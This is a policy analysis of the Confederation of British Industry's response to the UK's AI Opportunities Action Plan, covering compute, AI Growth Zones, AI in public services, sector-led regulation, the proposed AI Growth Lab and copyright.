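# The CBI's response to the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan and to proposed AI legislation

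## The CBI, the Action Plan and the first reaction

The Confederation of British Industry (CBI) is a membership body that lobbies the UK government on behalf of business. The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a set of 50 recommendations on artificial intelligence that the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the Labour government. They range from data centres and public datasets to the use of AI in public services and private firms. The government published the plan and its reply on 13 January 2025, and in the reply it also promised to consult on a law for the most powerful AI models. The CBI's members include companies that sell AI and companies that buy it, so it had reason to comment on nearly all of these proposals, but it has discussed only some of them in detail and barely commented on the rest.

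### Whom the CBI speaks for

The CBI works under a Royal Charter, and its members govern it through a council. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* lists 850 members as of October 2025, comprising 1,200 separately registered companies, plus more than 150,000 "trade association members". The last figure is the loosest. When a trade association such as the National Farmers' Union or UK Hospitality joins, the CBI counts that association's own members among the businesses it represents, though many of them may never have dealt with the CBI.

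In a 2024 governance note, the CBI claimed to speak for 170,000 businesses, with over 1,100 corporate members and nearly 150 trade associations. The counts of 170,000 and 150,000 use different categories, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of decline. But some of the CBI's biggest members did leave or suspend their membership after the Guardian published allegations of misconduct at the organisation in 2023. Membership reached its lowest point in April 2024 and, according to the CBI, had grown by a third by September 2025. Clifford's Plan therefore appeared while the CBI was still winning companies back.

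The CBI develops policy through committees. Its regional councils and subject committees bring together more than 600 senior people from over 400 member organisations, and CBI staff consult them every quarter. The chairs of all these bodies form the Chairs' Committee, which signs off the main policy positions. The Tech and Innovation Committee covers AI. In March 2025 the CBI listed 31 organisations on it, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, as well as Barclays, Airbus, DHL, a water company and five universities. The list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which, like Google, are among the companies best known for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). IBM and Microsoft also sat on the Chairs' Committee. The CBI's undated page for the Chairs' Committee doesn't name a chair of the Tech and Innovation Committee, which may mean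 that the post was vacant or that the page was unfinished.

A smaller AI and data working group does the detailed work. When the government consulted on copyright and AI, the CBI canvassed its members, including through this group, and submitted a response that "does not put forward a consensus view". It set out where members agreed, where they differed, and some principles for any solution. That was an honest way to handle a split membership. The split may also explain why the CBI can be precise about things every firm wants, such as clearer guidance, but vague where one member's gain is another's loss.

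The CBI responded more deliberately to proposed AI legislation. On 8 September 2025 the CBI (2025) announced that it was updating its stance on AI regulation, ahead of laws it expected in 2026. It asked members for written comments or short calls to inform a position paper due that autumn. It especially wanted to hear from general counsel, compliance, technology and risk teams, and businesses with experience of using AI. Most of those people work for deployers, which use AI in their own business or services, rather than for developers, which build it.

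AI is not the CBI's main concern. In its summary of its 2025 lobbying, the CBI reports 788 political meetings, including 235 with the business department and 108 with the Treasury. It gives no figure for the technology department, though it describes "co-creation" with that department and the Cabinet Office on proposals for technology adoption. Over a third of its press coverage that year concerned business costs, labour and immigration, and the energy transition.

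### Clifford's fifty recommendations

Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave Clifford the job on 26 July 2024, three weeks after Labour won the general election. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious research. TechUK's *Putting AI at the heart of Government's agenda* (2024) records that Kyle simultaneously announced an AI Opportunities Unit to carry out Clifford's proposals. In his written statement to Parliament on the day of publication, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), Kyle presented the Plan as part of the government's promise to make the economy grow faster.

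In *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Clifford (2025) judged the risk of investing too little in AI to be much greater than the risk of investing too much. If AI progress slows, Britain still gains from using today's systems and from having trained people and built infrastructure. If progress continues and Britain has not prepared, others abroad will make the important decisions. This argument concerns the plan as a whole, so one can accept it and still doubt any particular item.

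Clifford sorted the recommendations into three parts. The first covers the foundations: computing power (or "compute", the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on), data, skilled people, and regulation, including the public institute that tests advanced models. In the second, he urges the public sector to pilot AI tools quickly, spread those that work, and encourage private firms to do the same. The third concerns homegrown AI, as Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions among the companies that build the technology. The second part affects most CBI members most directly. The first also matters to them because it depends on planning and electricity supply, on which the CBI was lobbying long before people connected them with AI.

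Sir Keir Starmer, then prime minister, endorsed the Plan in his foreword to the government's reply, and ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs* reported that ministers planned to implement all 50 recommendations. The table in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) is more qualified. The government marked "Agree" against 25 of the first 28 recommendations, which range from compute to the duties of regulators. It partially agreed to two: creating a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI, and using the immigration system to attract graduates of leading AI universities. It recorded neither agreement nor disagreement on changing copyright law for text and data mining (the automated copying of works for analysis), noting only that it had launched a consultation. It intended to accept the recommendations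 on adoption in full.

Some of the recommendations marked "Agree" came with few specifics. For six consecutive recommendations on public data, the technology department undertook only to "explore how it will take forward this recommendation" and to publish details later. Others came with a site or a date. For example, the first AI Growth Zone, an area where data centres would get planning support and better access to power, was to be at Culham in Oxfordshire. A business group deciding in January 2025 whether to welcome the plan could see a clear direction but, for many items, only a promise of further documents.

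### January 2025

There is no known CBI statement on the Plan from 13 January 2025. The CBI's *Site Map* lists press releases by title in rough date order, and the entries for that part of January cover inflation and GDP figures, a regional appointment, and surveys of manufacturers and retailers. The gap is a little odd, because the CBI had responded to the government's AI strategy in 2021, to the white paper on AI governance in March 2023, and to both the prime minister's speech on AI and the AI summit that autumn. In February 2024 the CBI (2024) applauded the previous, Conservative government for not rushing to legislate. The list doesn't prove that the CBI said nothing about the Plan, since a spokesperson may have commented to a newspaper or the CBI may have taken a page down.

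The nearest release on economic policy is the CBI's reply to Chancellor Rachel Reeves's growth speech of 29 January. The speech is best remembered for supporting a third runway at Heathrow, and a reply to it would be weak evidence of what the CBI thought of Clifford's recommendations.

The CBI's page on copyright is a better guide. It is undated but probably dates from early 2025, because the government opened the copyright consultation at the end of 2024. The CBI "fully endorses" the government's focus on economic growth and welcomes its recognition of what AI could do across all sectors. It also wants regulation that is clear and balanced enough for firms to invest, and that protects the rights of creators. The CBI does not name the Plan on this page. It probably liked the general direction of policy in early 2025, but nothing on the page shows that it backed any particular one of the 50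 recommendations.

Other business groups responded sooner. The technology trade association techUK called the Plan ambitious on the day it was published. *The UK's AI moment*, from techUK, described the government's response as a broad acceptance and a statement of intent, and noted that details of funding and delivery were still to come, some of them in the Spending Review. John Dickie, chief executive of the London business group BusinessLDN, said that the Plan "rightly recognises" the need to seize the opportunities of AI, and that doing so would require faster planning permission and grid connections for data centres, training for workers, and a responsive immigration system.

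Neither techUK's statement nor BusinessLDN's can stand in for the CBI's, although Dickie's list resembles what the CBI asks of government on most subjects and techUK is a CBI member with a seat on the Tech and Innovation Committee. techUK represents technology companies and BusinessLDN represents London employers. The CBI has to represent suppliers, customers and rights holders together, and on copyright at least it could not get them to agree.

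### *The Adoption Decade*

The CBI gave its fullest account of its views on AI nineteen months later, on 18 August 2026, when it published *The Adoption Decade* with the management consultancy Oliver Wyman. The report's central idea is an "execution divide" between firms that have redesigned their work around AI and firms still running pilots. The two organisations want government to treat the spread of AI through business as a national productivity mission. Many of their recommendations cover the same subjects as Clifford's Action Plan, including public compute, AI Growth Zones and the use of AI in public services. The CBI's press release, *UK must accelerate trusted AI adoption to drive growth* (2026), does not mention the Action Plan. It says the country's problem is now delivery rather than strategy or invention.

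The Accelerating AI Adoption Taskforce shaped the report. Rain Newton-Smith, the CBI's chief executive, and Lisa Quest, who heads Oliver Wyman in the UK and Ireland, signed the foreword as co-chairs. The acknowledgements list people from 13 organisations: Zurich, Kier, BT, AstraZeneca, Smith+Nephew, Capita, Evri, Sage, Lloyds Banking Group, Accenture, Asda, Pearson and CPI, the Centre for Process Innovation. They also thank the Tech and Innovation Committee, the working group on AI and data protection, a panel of AI experts from civil society, and government representatives, without naming individuals. The taskforce list includes no developers of frontier AI and no trade unions, although the report calls for workers to be partners in the effort.

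Several of these organisations earn money when other firms adopt AI. Accenture sells the consulting and systems work that adoption requires. Sage sells business software, Capita runs outsourced services, and Pearson sells training. Oliver Wyman advises companies on the kind of transformation the report recommends, and it belongs to the Marsh group, which held seats on the CBI's Financial Services Committee and President's Committee in 2025. When these organisations conclude that the value of AI depends more on implementation than on access to the technology, and that Britain is strong in assurance and specialist implementation, they are also describing a market for their own services. The CBI has a different stake, since it would convene the Business AI Adoption Delivery Group that the report proposes.

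That interest does not make the conclusion wrong. Asda, Evri, Kier and AstraZeneca are on the taskforce mainly as users of AI, and they have good reason to avoid a bad purchase. But the interest does affect how much weight the numbers deserve. The main statistic in the CBI's press release comes from research by the Oliver Wyman Forum and the New York Stock Exchange, in which 49% of "AI deployment leaders" reported returns that met or exceeded their expectations, against 15% of "laggards". The firms reported their own returns and judged them against their own expectations. Firms with good results are also the most likely to continue deploying AI and become leaders, so the gap cannot show that a laggard would earn the same return by copying them.

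The economic chapter deserves the same caution. Its survey of forecasts leaves out organisations with a "natural bias" arising from their business model. That rule is sensible, but it would have excluded Oliver Wyman itself. The chapter estimates the gains from AI if things go well, since it assumes no negative shocks on the ground that the right policies can contain the risks. It also concedes that it is too early to see any benefit in GDP.

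The report is much more reliable as a record of the CBI's own position. The acknowledgements do not mention the Chairs' Committee, which signs off formal policy, but Newton-Smith put her name to the text and the CBI campaigned on it. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called it "a welcome contribution to the discussion" but did not commit to any of its recommendations in the comment that the CBI printed.

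By then the government that had commissioned Clifford had changed. Kyle had moved to the business department in September 2025, and Starmer resigned as prime minister in June 2026. In January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had led on AI, digital policy and innovation. By August 2026 that responsibility was split between three departments: the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the Cabinet Office, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. A Prime Minister's AI Taskforce led on the use of AI in the public sector. The CBI and Oliver Wyman saw the new arrangement as a chance to bring AI closer to business policy and public services, provided that someone coordinated it. The Plan had assumed a simpler structure, with one unit in one department reporting regularly to the technology secretary on progress across government.

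## Compute, AI Growth Zones and AI in public services

The CBI comes closest to an overall assessment of Clifford's Plan in *The Adoption Decade*. The CBI and Oliver Wyman list the Plan among the initiatives that have given Britain "a strong policy foundation for AI", and ask the government to concentrate on implementation. Most of their recommendations on infrastructure and public services take a measure already in the Plan and add conditions about who should benefit from it.

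In *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, published on 29 January 2026, the government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. A data science team in Number 10 built the dashboard that tracks them, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. The government can meet a commitment long before anyone benefits. For example, it can designate a zone for data centres years before a data centre there has any power.

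### Public compute

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the set of publicly funded AI computers that researchers and smaller firms can use. Clifford wanted the government to expand it at least 20-fold by 2030. He thought a 20-fold expansion would cost much less than 20 times as much because hardware keeps improving. But demand for computing power would grow too, so Britain would have to keep adding capacity just to keep up. He expected public compute to remain the smallest part of the national supply, behind private data centres in Britain and capacity shared with other countries. He valued it because the government could direct it to national priorities and use it to keep critical services running if the market failed.

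The government launched the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025 and earmarked up to £250 million for extra cloud capacity. In January 2026 it confirmed plans to expand the Cambridge supercomputer sixfold by that spring. Starmer put the total commitment at £2 billion.

The government's summary of progress shows AI compute capacity rising from 2 exaFLOPs (2 billion billion calculations per second) in 2024 to 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. Since 420 is 20 times 21, the government appears to measure its 20-fold expansion from the 2025 level, which makes the target far more demanding than 20 times the 2024 level. The tenfold jump in 2025 owed little to the Plan, because the government's reply to Clifford already listed Isambard-AI among the machines researchers would soon use.

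The CBI supports further expansion but does not propose its own multiple. It is more interested in who gets access, and wants the government to direct the AIRR to areas of strategic value. It names eight, including healthcare, climate, defence and financial services, and adds "other high-productivity sectors". Clifford had warned that spreading compute thinly would achieve little, but this list is so broad that it does not help an official choose between two good applications.

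The CBI's procedural requests are more useful. It wants transparent criteria for allocating compute, targets for how quickly applicants get access, and support for users without large computing teams. A small company with a good project may be unable to use a free supercomputer if nobody on its staff knows how to run one.

Published criteria are in tension with Clifford's approach. He wanted programme directors to have "significant autonomy", as they do at the American defence research agency DARPA, so that they could quickly give a lot of compute to a promising project. Published criteria protect outsiders from favouritism, but they also make it harder to back an unusual idea quickly. The government could reserve some capacity for each method. The CBI's recommendation on the AIRR does not mention the directors or discuss the trade-off.

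Few CBI members are likely to use the AIRR. The CBI says that most business adoption will rely on smaller models suited to particular tasks, and that most workloads can run on global cloud services. It also sees public machines as places to test British chips, software and cooling systems. Clifford similarly suggested setting aside parts of national supercomputers for new hardware. Neither he nor the CBI thought Britain should try to match American or Chinese spending, and Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, said in January 2026 that "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China".

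### AI Growth Zones

A data centre needs planning permission, a large grid connection and customers for its capacity, and a delay to any of these can hold up the whole project. The government tries to arrange all three together in AI Growth Zones. Clifford wanted the power to be clean, and preferred places with spare energy capacity, such as former industrial towns and coastal Scotland. A government Delivery Unit is now responsible for brokering power, planning and "offtake", meaning customers' agreements to use a data centre's capacity. Zones in Scotland and North East England also get energy discounts.

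By January 2026 there were five AI Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, Lanarkshire and the North East. The progress report credits them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. The first, at Culham, was to begin with a 100-megawatt data centre and grow to 500 megawatts, if the government could agree terms with a private partner.

The £28.2 billion investment figure may be much less firm than it looks. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) summarised research by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, on which the writer had advised. When the government announced the North East zone in September 2025, it spoke of up to £20 billion in investment. The technology department later described that sum, in reply to a freedom of information request, as an estimate of the extra investment required to use the site's electricity supply. If the £28.2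 billion includes it, most of the total is an estimate rather than committed money.

Ten large data centres in the region had also received planning permission six months before the announcement, and developers planned no others. EuropeanPowell concluded that the designation added nothing in practice. That slightly overstates the case, since a zone could still help those ten sites get electricity sooner, but the government should not credit the zone with the original plans to build them.

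Electricity is the harder problem. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) draws on a July 2026 consultation by Ofgem, the energy regulator. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the queue of projects seeking a grid connection to draw power grew from 41 gigawatts to 125. Data centres made up about 73 gigawatts of that, across some 315 projects, while only about 2 gigawatts of data centres had a connection. Forty projects of 500 megawatts or more accounted for 43% of the data centre queue. Developers will probably never build many of these projects, so the 73 gigawatts is a poor forecast of demand, but the queue still holds up serious projects stuck behind speculative ones.

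Data centre operators say much the same. In a survey covered in BusinessGreen's *70 per cent of data centre operators claim grid access limiting expansion* (2026), 70% said grid access was limiting their expansion, and 79% had suffered some electrical disruption in the past year. Operators have an interest in complaining about the grid, but Ofgem's count supports them.

Nscale, a cloud company backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, planned a £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, with Microsoft as its main tenant. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, attributed the project's delay to a lack of grid power. Microsoft has since withdrawn and the opening has slipped to the 2030s, according to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026). Loughton is not in any of the five zones, so the delay supports the case for having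 zones but does not show whether they work. The government shows no sign of changing course, and in November 2026 the growth minister said that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure", as Chen reported in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (2026).

The CBI wants more of this model, with three departments offering developers a single coordinated route through planning, power, permits, and broadband and mobile connections. It also wants the zones to support new energy sources, storage and grid technology where these help get data centres built "without displacing wider industrial demand". The CBI's members have competing interests here, because moving data centres up the queue would benefit cloud companies but might hurt manufacturers waiting for their own connections.

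If an AI Growth Zone brings new generation or storage, its data centres need not take capacity from other users. If it only gives them priority on a grid with fixed capacity, other users wait longer. The CBI does not say who should come first in that case, or who should pay to strengthen the network. As with copyright, it states a principle that all its members can accept and leaves these decisions to the government.

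The CBI says AI Growth Zones should not become "isolated data centre locations". It wants ministers to get every zone to set out publicly how it will spread the use of AI and benefit the surrounding area, as well as what it will build. It wants the benefits to include apprenticeships, university partnerships, work for small suppliers, reuse of waste heat, and help for local firms and public services that want to adopt AI. The government has given each zone £5 million for local adoption. Across five zones, that is £25 million, or less than 0.1% of the investment the government claims for them.

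The CBI doesn't ask for a larger sum or propose any penalty for a zone that ignores its plan. Publishing the plan would still give councils and local firms something to cite when dealing with a developer. It would help if they were involved in writing it, because businesses have dominated the discussion so far. Spotlight on Corruption found that businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations in ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026.

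The CBI wants any AI infrastructure that receives public support to be demonstrably resilient, with plans for cyberattacks, supplier failures and recovery. This is a firmer obligation than it usually proposes for business. It also wants Britain to become the leading market for financing and insuring AI infrastructure. London has a large insurance industry, but Oliver Wyman's parent, Marsh, works in risk and reinsurance and could profit directly from this policy.

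### AI in public services

Clifford thought that the public sector had some good AI projects but that most were small and isolated. He proposed an approach called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Officials would first track what AI can do and match it to problems in public services. They would then test promising tools quickly, publish the results, and centrally fund the successful ones so that other organisations could use them.

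Much of this depends on procurement. Clifford wanted small pilots to get money with little paperwork, and controls to tighten as the sums grew. Startups would be paid for each competition round they got through. For larger systems, he wanted reusable code and common technical standards so departments would not keep buying the same thing separately.

The government's best example of AI used at scale is in the NHS, where it now assists with a third of chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. The NHS programme began before the Plan, and Clifford cited its £21 million fund as a model for others. The number of scans measures how widely hospitals use the technology but not how many patients benefit.

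Most of the other projects in the progress report were at an earlier stage:

- Minute, which writes up meetings, supported 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities.
- Extract turns old planning documents into usable data, and the government expected to offer it to all councils by spring 2026.
- A tool to help planners decide applications had reached the tender stage. The aim was to halve processing times for the simplest cases, with a national rollout from 2027.
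- AI tutoring, which could eventually reach 450,000 children on free school meals, was about to enter trials.

The government had also created a single point of contact for companies selling AI, and "AI Accelerator Tenders" meant to get products working at regional scale within six months.

The CBI accepts this approach and wants it to move faster. It wants departments to turn pilots into components that others can reuse, adopt common standards and publish what they learn. It says they should start with widely used services where AI might reduce backlogs or make access easier. This order is sensible because small savings on each case add up quickly. Mistakes can add up in the same way, so the CBI also asks for transparency and human oversight.

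The CBI also wants the government to be an "anchor customer", one whose orders are large and steady enough for suppliers to invest. It points out that earlier governments used their buying power to spread cloud computing and cybersecurity standards. The precedent is reasonable, though the CBI doesn't estimate how much private adoption those purchases led to.

The CBI also wants procurement to spread good practice. Suppliers would have to offer "proportionate evidence" that they had designed a system around its users, consulted frontline staff, kept meaningful human oversight and improved the service. Buyers would also consider security, data protection, explainability and compatibility with other systems, and might eventually give credit to firms that follow the voluntary adoption code the CBI is promoting. The CBI insists that these requirements should not become a new compliance barrier,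 especially for small firms. A large outsourcing company can assemble the evidence much more easily than a startup with ten employees. Clifford's sliding scale would help if buyers asked for very little evidence for a pilot and required all of it only before a national rollout, but the CBI does not specify such thresholds.

### The "execution divide"

The CBI's case for urgency rests on the "execution divide". Its headline evidence is that 49% of deployment leaders met their own expectations for returns, against 15% of laggards. A company counted as a leader if it used AI tools or agents at scale in at least two areas, such as customer service and forecasting. The figures come from *The CEO Agenda 2026* (Kreacic, Romeo and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 415 chief executives by the Oliver Wyman Forum and the New York Stock Exchange between 12 January and 13 March 2026. Of these, 231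 were in North America, 132 in Europe, 36 in Asia-Pacific and 16 elsewhere. The published breakdown has no separate figure for Britain. The companies were mostly big, and 228 had annual revenue above $1 billion.

Oliver Wyman's *CEOs Convert Disruption Into Competitive Advantage* (2026), the press release for the survey, puts the lower figure at 17%, while its *How UK businesses can scale AI and boost productivity* puts it at 15%. The latter also describes all 415 chief executives as heads of companies listed in New York, although 149 of them ran private companies. Neither discrepancy changes the overall findings.

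The larger difficulty is interpreting the 15%, because 53% of chief executives across the whole survey said it was too early to assess their returns, up from 41% a year before. Companies still running pilots are the most likely to give that answer. A laggard outside the 15% may therefore have no returns to measure yet, rather than disappointing ones. Part of the gap would appear even if AI eventually produced equal returns for every company.

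Company size may explain some of the rest of the gap. About 45% of large companies had scaled AI in operations and customer service, compared with about 20% of small ones. Nearly five times as many of the very largest companies as midsize ones reported cost savings above 10%. Large companies have more data, money and repetitive work to automate, which could lead to both wider deployment and better returns. Industry also matters, since technology, media and telecoms companies reported unusually high savings. The CBI describes the gap as "within industries", but the 49% and 15% figures cover the whole survey.

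Kreacic and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "Deployment drives ROI", or return on investment. Some of their evidence fits the CBI's argument, since 49% of the leaders were redesigning how work gets done, against 32% of companies stuck in pilots. Redesigning work quite plausibly improves returns, but companies with good managers probably both redesign work more often and get more from any new technology. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, and Kreacic and colleagues themselves describe organisational change and AI returns as "mutually reinforcing".

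Even if deployment does cause better returns, the survey doesn't show that the CBI's proposals would help, because it did not test public compute, Growth Zones, government procurement or any other policy. Finding out whether such measures close the gap would require comparing British firms that received help with similar firms that did not, ideally by introducing the help in some regions before others. The CBI also cites government research on British adopters, in which 35% reported new or improved products but only 12% reported a measurable rise in revenue. This is better evidence of a problem in Britain, but it doesn't show which policies would fix it either.

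### The Business AI Adoption Delivery Group

To advance this work, the CBI wants government and industry to form a temporary partnership called the Business AI Adoption Delivery Group, but it does not say how long the group should last. The CBI would convene the group with other partners, the AI minister would sponsor it, and it would report to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Because the Taskforce leads on the public sector, the CBI wants private firms to get equal attention.

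The group's first job would be to agree a scorecard for 2031. The CBI has drafted one with 11 headline measures, but only one measure, the share of businesses that innovate, has a numerical baseline. Britain ranks 22nd in the OECD on this measure, and the CBI wants it in the top three. Most of the others, including access to public compute and the resilience of Growth Zones, still need a baseline. The provisional productivity target is a gain from AI of about 0.5 percentage points a year, the top of the range the report gives as plausible. The CBI rightly labels these targets as indicative.

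The scorecard is a good idea because it would track results, such as how long applicants wait for compute, whereas the government's count of 38 actions tracks commitments. The CBI's role as convener is more awkward. It says the group would "hold government and business to account for progress", but the group would be judging the CBI's own members and promoting the CBI's own recommendations. Independent statisticians could reduce that problem, and the CBI wants the Office for National Statistics to help with definitions and quality checks.

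Narayan, the AI minister, did not mention the group in his reply to the report. He said instead that the government was already working to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030 and spending more than £200 million to help workers and businesses adopt the technology. As far as is known, the government has not since announced that it has agreed to set up the group.

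## Rules for businesses that use AI

Most companies buy AI tools rather than train their own models. They use them to answer customers, check invoices or sort job applications, so the laws that matter most to them are the ones that govern those activities. Britain has no general AI statute. Existing regulators apply existing law to AI in their own fields, and the CBI has supported this approach, known as sector-led regulation, under both Conservative and Labour governments. The CBI's main complaint is that firms struggle to find out which regulator to ask.

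### The AI Governance Hub

The CBI made this complaint in early 2023, while Conservative ministers were preparing a white paper on AI. Its paper *Regulating AI* gives the example of a financial services firm that had to consider an auditing framework from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, as well as planned changes to the law on automated decisions and guidance that the Financial Conduct Authority was still developing. Nobody had told the firm which took precedence or whom to approach first.

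The CBI proposed an AI Governance Hub, preferably in the Cabinet Office. Businesses would go there first with questions about AI. The Hub would publish a roadmap of the rules and look for gaps and overlaps. It might also lend experts to regulators that lacked them. It would have no enforcement powers and no basis in statute. The CBI did not want to give the job to an existing regulator, because that regulator might in effect become the AI regulator. It also thought a loose agreement between regulators, like the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), would leave the government with too little oversight.

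The white paper, published that March, set out five principles for regulators to apply, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. The CBI opposed a legal duty on regulators to have regard to these principles in *AI regulation*, its response to the white paper. It argued that regulators already had strong mandates and that a statutory duty might make them less flexible as the technology changed. It wanted technical standards to stay voluntary for much the same reason, and it opposed a general requirement to tell people when AI is in use. It proposed instead that regulators be required to publish clear guidance on each principle.

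The worry about losing flexibility is a good argument against detailed technical rules, which can go out of date within months. It is a weaker argument against a duty to consider fairness and safety, because both will still matter when current models have been replaced.

In February 2024 the government promised not to rush into legislation. It also gave regulators £10 million, set up a steering committee and confirmed a pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub. The CBI publicly applauded these measures and, in an explainer for its members, matched most of them to its own requests. They fit those requests less closely than the explainer suggested. The DRCF ran the pilot with its four members (the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority), an arrangement close to the one the CBI had argued against a year earlier. The government also expected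 mandatory measures to become necessary later.

### "No wrong door"

By August 2026 the CBI was no longer asking for a separate Hub, but it still wanted most of what the Hub would have done. In *The Adoption Decade*, the CBI denies that Britain has a "regulatory vacuum" for AI. Data protection, equality, consumer, product safety, employment, and health and safety law all apply to a decision whether or not software helped make it. The CBI wants to keep the sector-led model and proposes a "no wrong door" system to make it easier to use. A firm could take its question to any relevant regulator, which would give an informed first answer and direct the firm to any others it needed. The DRCF would coordinate questions for the digital regulators, and the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government body launched in 2024, would do the same for the rest.

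Suppose a retailer with 300 employees buys a tool that ranks job applicants, and wants to reject the bottom half without anyone reading their applications. Data protection law governs how the retailer uses applicants' information and limits which decisions it can leave to an automated system. Equality law forbids it to discriminate. The retailer did not build the tool and may not know how it produces the ranking.

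Under the CBI's system, the retailer might start with the ICO. The ICO would explain the data protection rules, point out that equality law also applies, and name the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces it. Ranking applicants is a fairly common use of AI, so that answer might be enough. If the tool also interviewed people and made offers by itself, the regulators would have to agree a joint position, perhaps with a named case lead to avoid delays. The retailer could also consult a published map of the regulators, with anonymised case studies, typical evidence requirements and expected timelines.

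Two of the CBI's other proposals would help the retailer. The CBI wants the ICO to finalise its March 2026 draft guidance on automated decisions and add practical examples, including for HR tools. The CBI also wants developers to use standard documentation, so that a deployer can see what the developer has already tested. The developer would be responsible for the model's design, and the retailer for the data it entered, how it used the ranking and the people who oversaw it.

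The retailer would spend less time and money finding out what the law requires, but its legal duties would not change. It could still face a claim if the ranking put disabled applicants at a disadvantage, and the CBI does not say that following a regulator's first answer would protect the retailer. A rejected applicant would gain no new right to an explanation or compensation, though she might benefit if good advice persuaded the retailer to have a person review the rejections.

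This example also shows that the design could leave out the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which is not one of the DRCF's four members. The CBI asks the Regulatory Innovation Office to bring in "wider sector regulators", but the Commission is not a sector regulator, since equality law applies to every employer. The CBI also accepts that an economy-wide role on AI would go beyond that office's current remit. Unless the government specifies who brings in the Commission, the retailer could get a thorough answer on data protection and very little on discrimination.

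The retailer would face stricter rules if it used the same tool to hire in Dublin. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and classes recruitment as high-risk, which brings specific duties on documentation, human oversight and monitoring. The CBI accepts that exporters have to comply with the Act but doesn't want Britain to copy it. It prefers common standards, so that firms can reuse the same evidence in several countries. That would reduce the cost of having different rules but not remove it, and in 2023 the CBI warned that conflicting rules could make AI products more expensive in Britain or keep them out altogether. A company that has to build the EU's controls anyway also gains less from Britain's flexibility.

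### The AI Growth Lab and the Regulating for Growth Bill

The government proposed the AI Growth Lab for cases where the law forbids what a firm wants to do. *AI Growth Lab*, a call for evidence that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued on 21 October 2025, gives radiology as one example. A registered professional must take legal responsibility for interpreting a scan, so an AI system can help but cannot do the job alone. The Lab could relax that requirement for a closely supervised pilot, stop the pilot if it went badly, and recommend a permanent change in the law if it went well.

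Regulators call these controlled trials "sandboxes", and most British ones only offer advice. The Lab would need legislation because it would change the rules. The department suggested that an Act could let ministers set up individual sandboxes through secondary legislation, which Parliament scrutinises less closely. Either a central government team or a lead regulator would run each one. The department's provisional list of laws that sandboxes could not change includes consumer protection, safety, workers' protections, fundamental rights and intellectual property, so the retailer probably could not use the Lab to avoid discrimination law.

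DSIT expected companies in the Lab to attract 6.6 times more investment than they would without it. The Lab alone is unlikely to have that effect, because regulators tend to pick promising companies for sandboxes, and investors would have backed many of them anyway. The Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* welcomes the idea but lists skills gaps and data that isn't ready among the bigger barriers to adoption. CBI members complained of similar problems, which suggests that few of them are waiting for an exemption from the law.

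The government took evidence until 7 January 2026. Asked in Parliament whether the government would publish a response, the AI minister, Narayan, said only that the findings would inform further policy (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By then the King's Speech of 13 May had announced broader sandbox powers in a Regulating for Growth Bill. The speech contained no dedicated AI Bill, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

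The Regulating for Growth Bill has two main parts, according to another law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright. The first would strengthen regulators' Growth Duty, their legal duty to consider economic growth, and let ministers issue "strategic steers" on what growth means in each field. The second would create the sandbox powers. Pinsent Masons reported that ministers could modify or suspend existing laws during live trials and permanently remove legal barriers if the trials succeeded. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones warned that this could become a "Henry VIII power grab", meaning ministers could change Acts of Parliament without a new Act.

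On 7 September Chancellor John Healey said the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). In October the government began scoping a separate sandbox for AI agents in cyber security (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). There is no known record that ministers had introduced the Bill to Parliament by early December 2026.

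The CBI supports the Lab but has said little about it. In 2023 it asked for a sandbox covering several sectors and regulators. On the day the call for evidence opened, the CBI (2025) praised the government for tackling costly regulation but did not mention AI or the Lab. In 2026 it named the Lab in the title of its main recommendation on regulation, but none of the six detailed proposals under that title deals with the Lab, so the CBI did not say there which laws should be off limits or who should run the trials.

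The CBI thinks a stronger Growth Duty could encourage regulators to give businesses substantive help the first time they ask, without lowering standards. This is hard to reconcile with its 2023 view that a legal duty to consider fairness and safety would make regulators less agile, since a stronger duty to consider growth might do the same. The CBI could reply that the Growth Duty already exists and is not tied to one technology. That is a fair distinction, but the CBI still seems to mind statutory duties less when they favour business.

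### Copyright

The CBI was split on copyright and had no consensus view, so it left open whether a developer should need permission to copy works to train a model. The split probably reflects different commercial interests. For example, a publisher wants payment when a developer copies its books, the developer wants to copy them cheaply, and a bank that uses the finished model wants to be sure that nobody will sue it.

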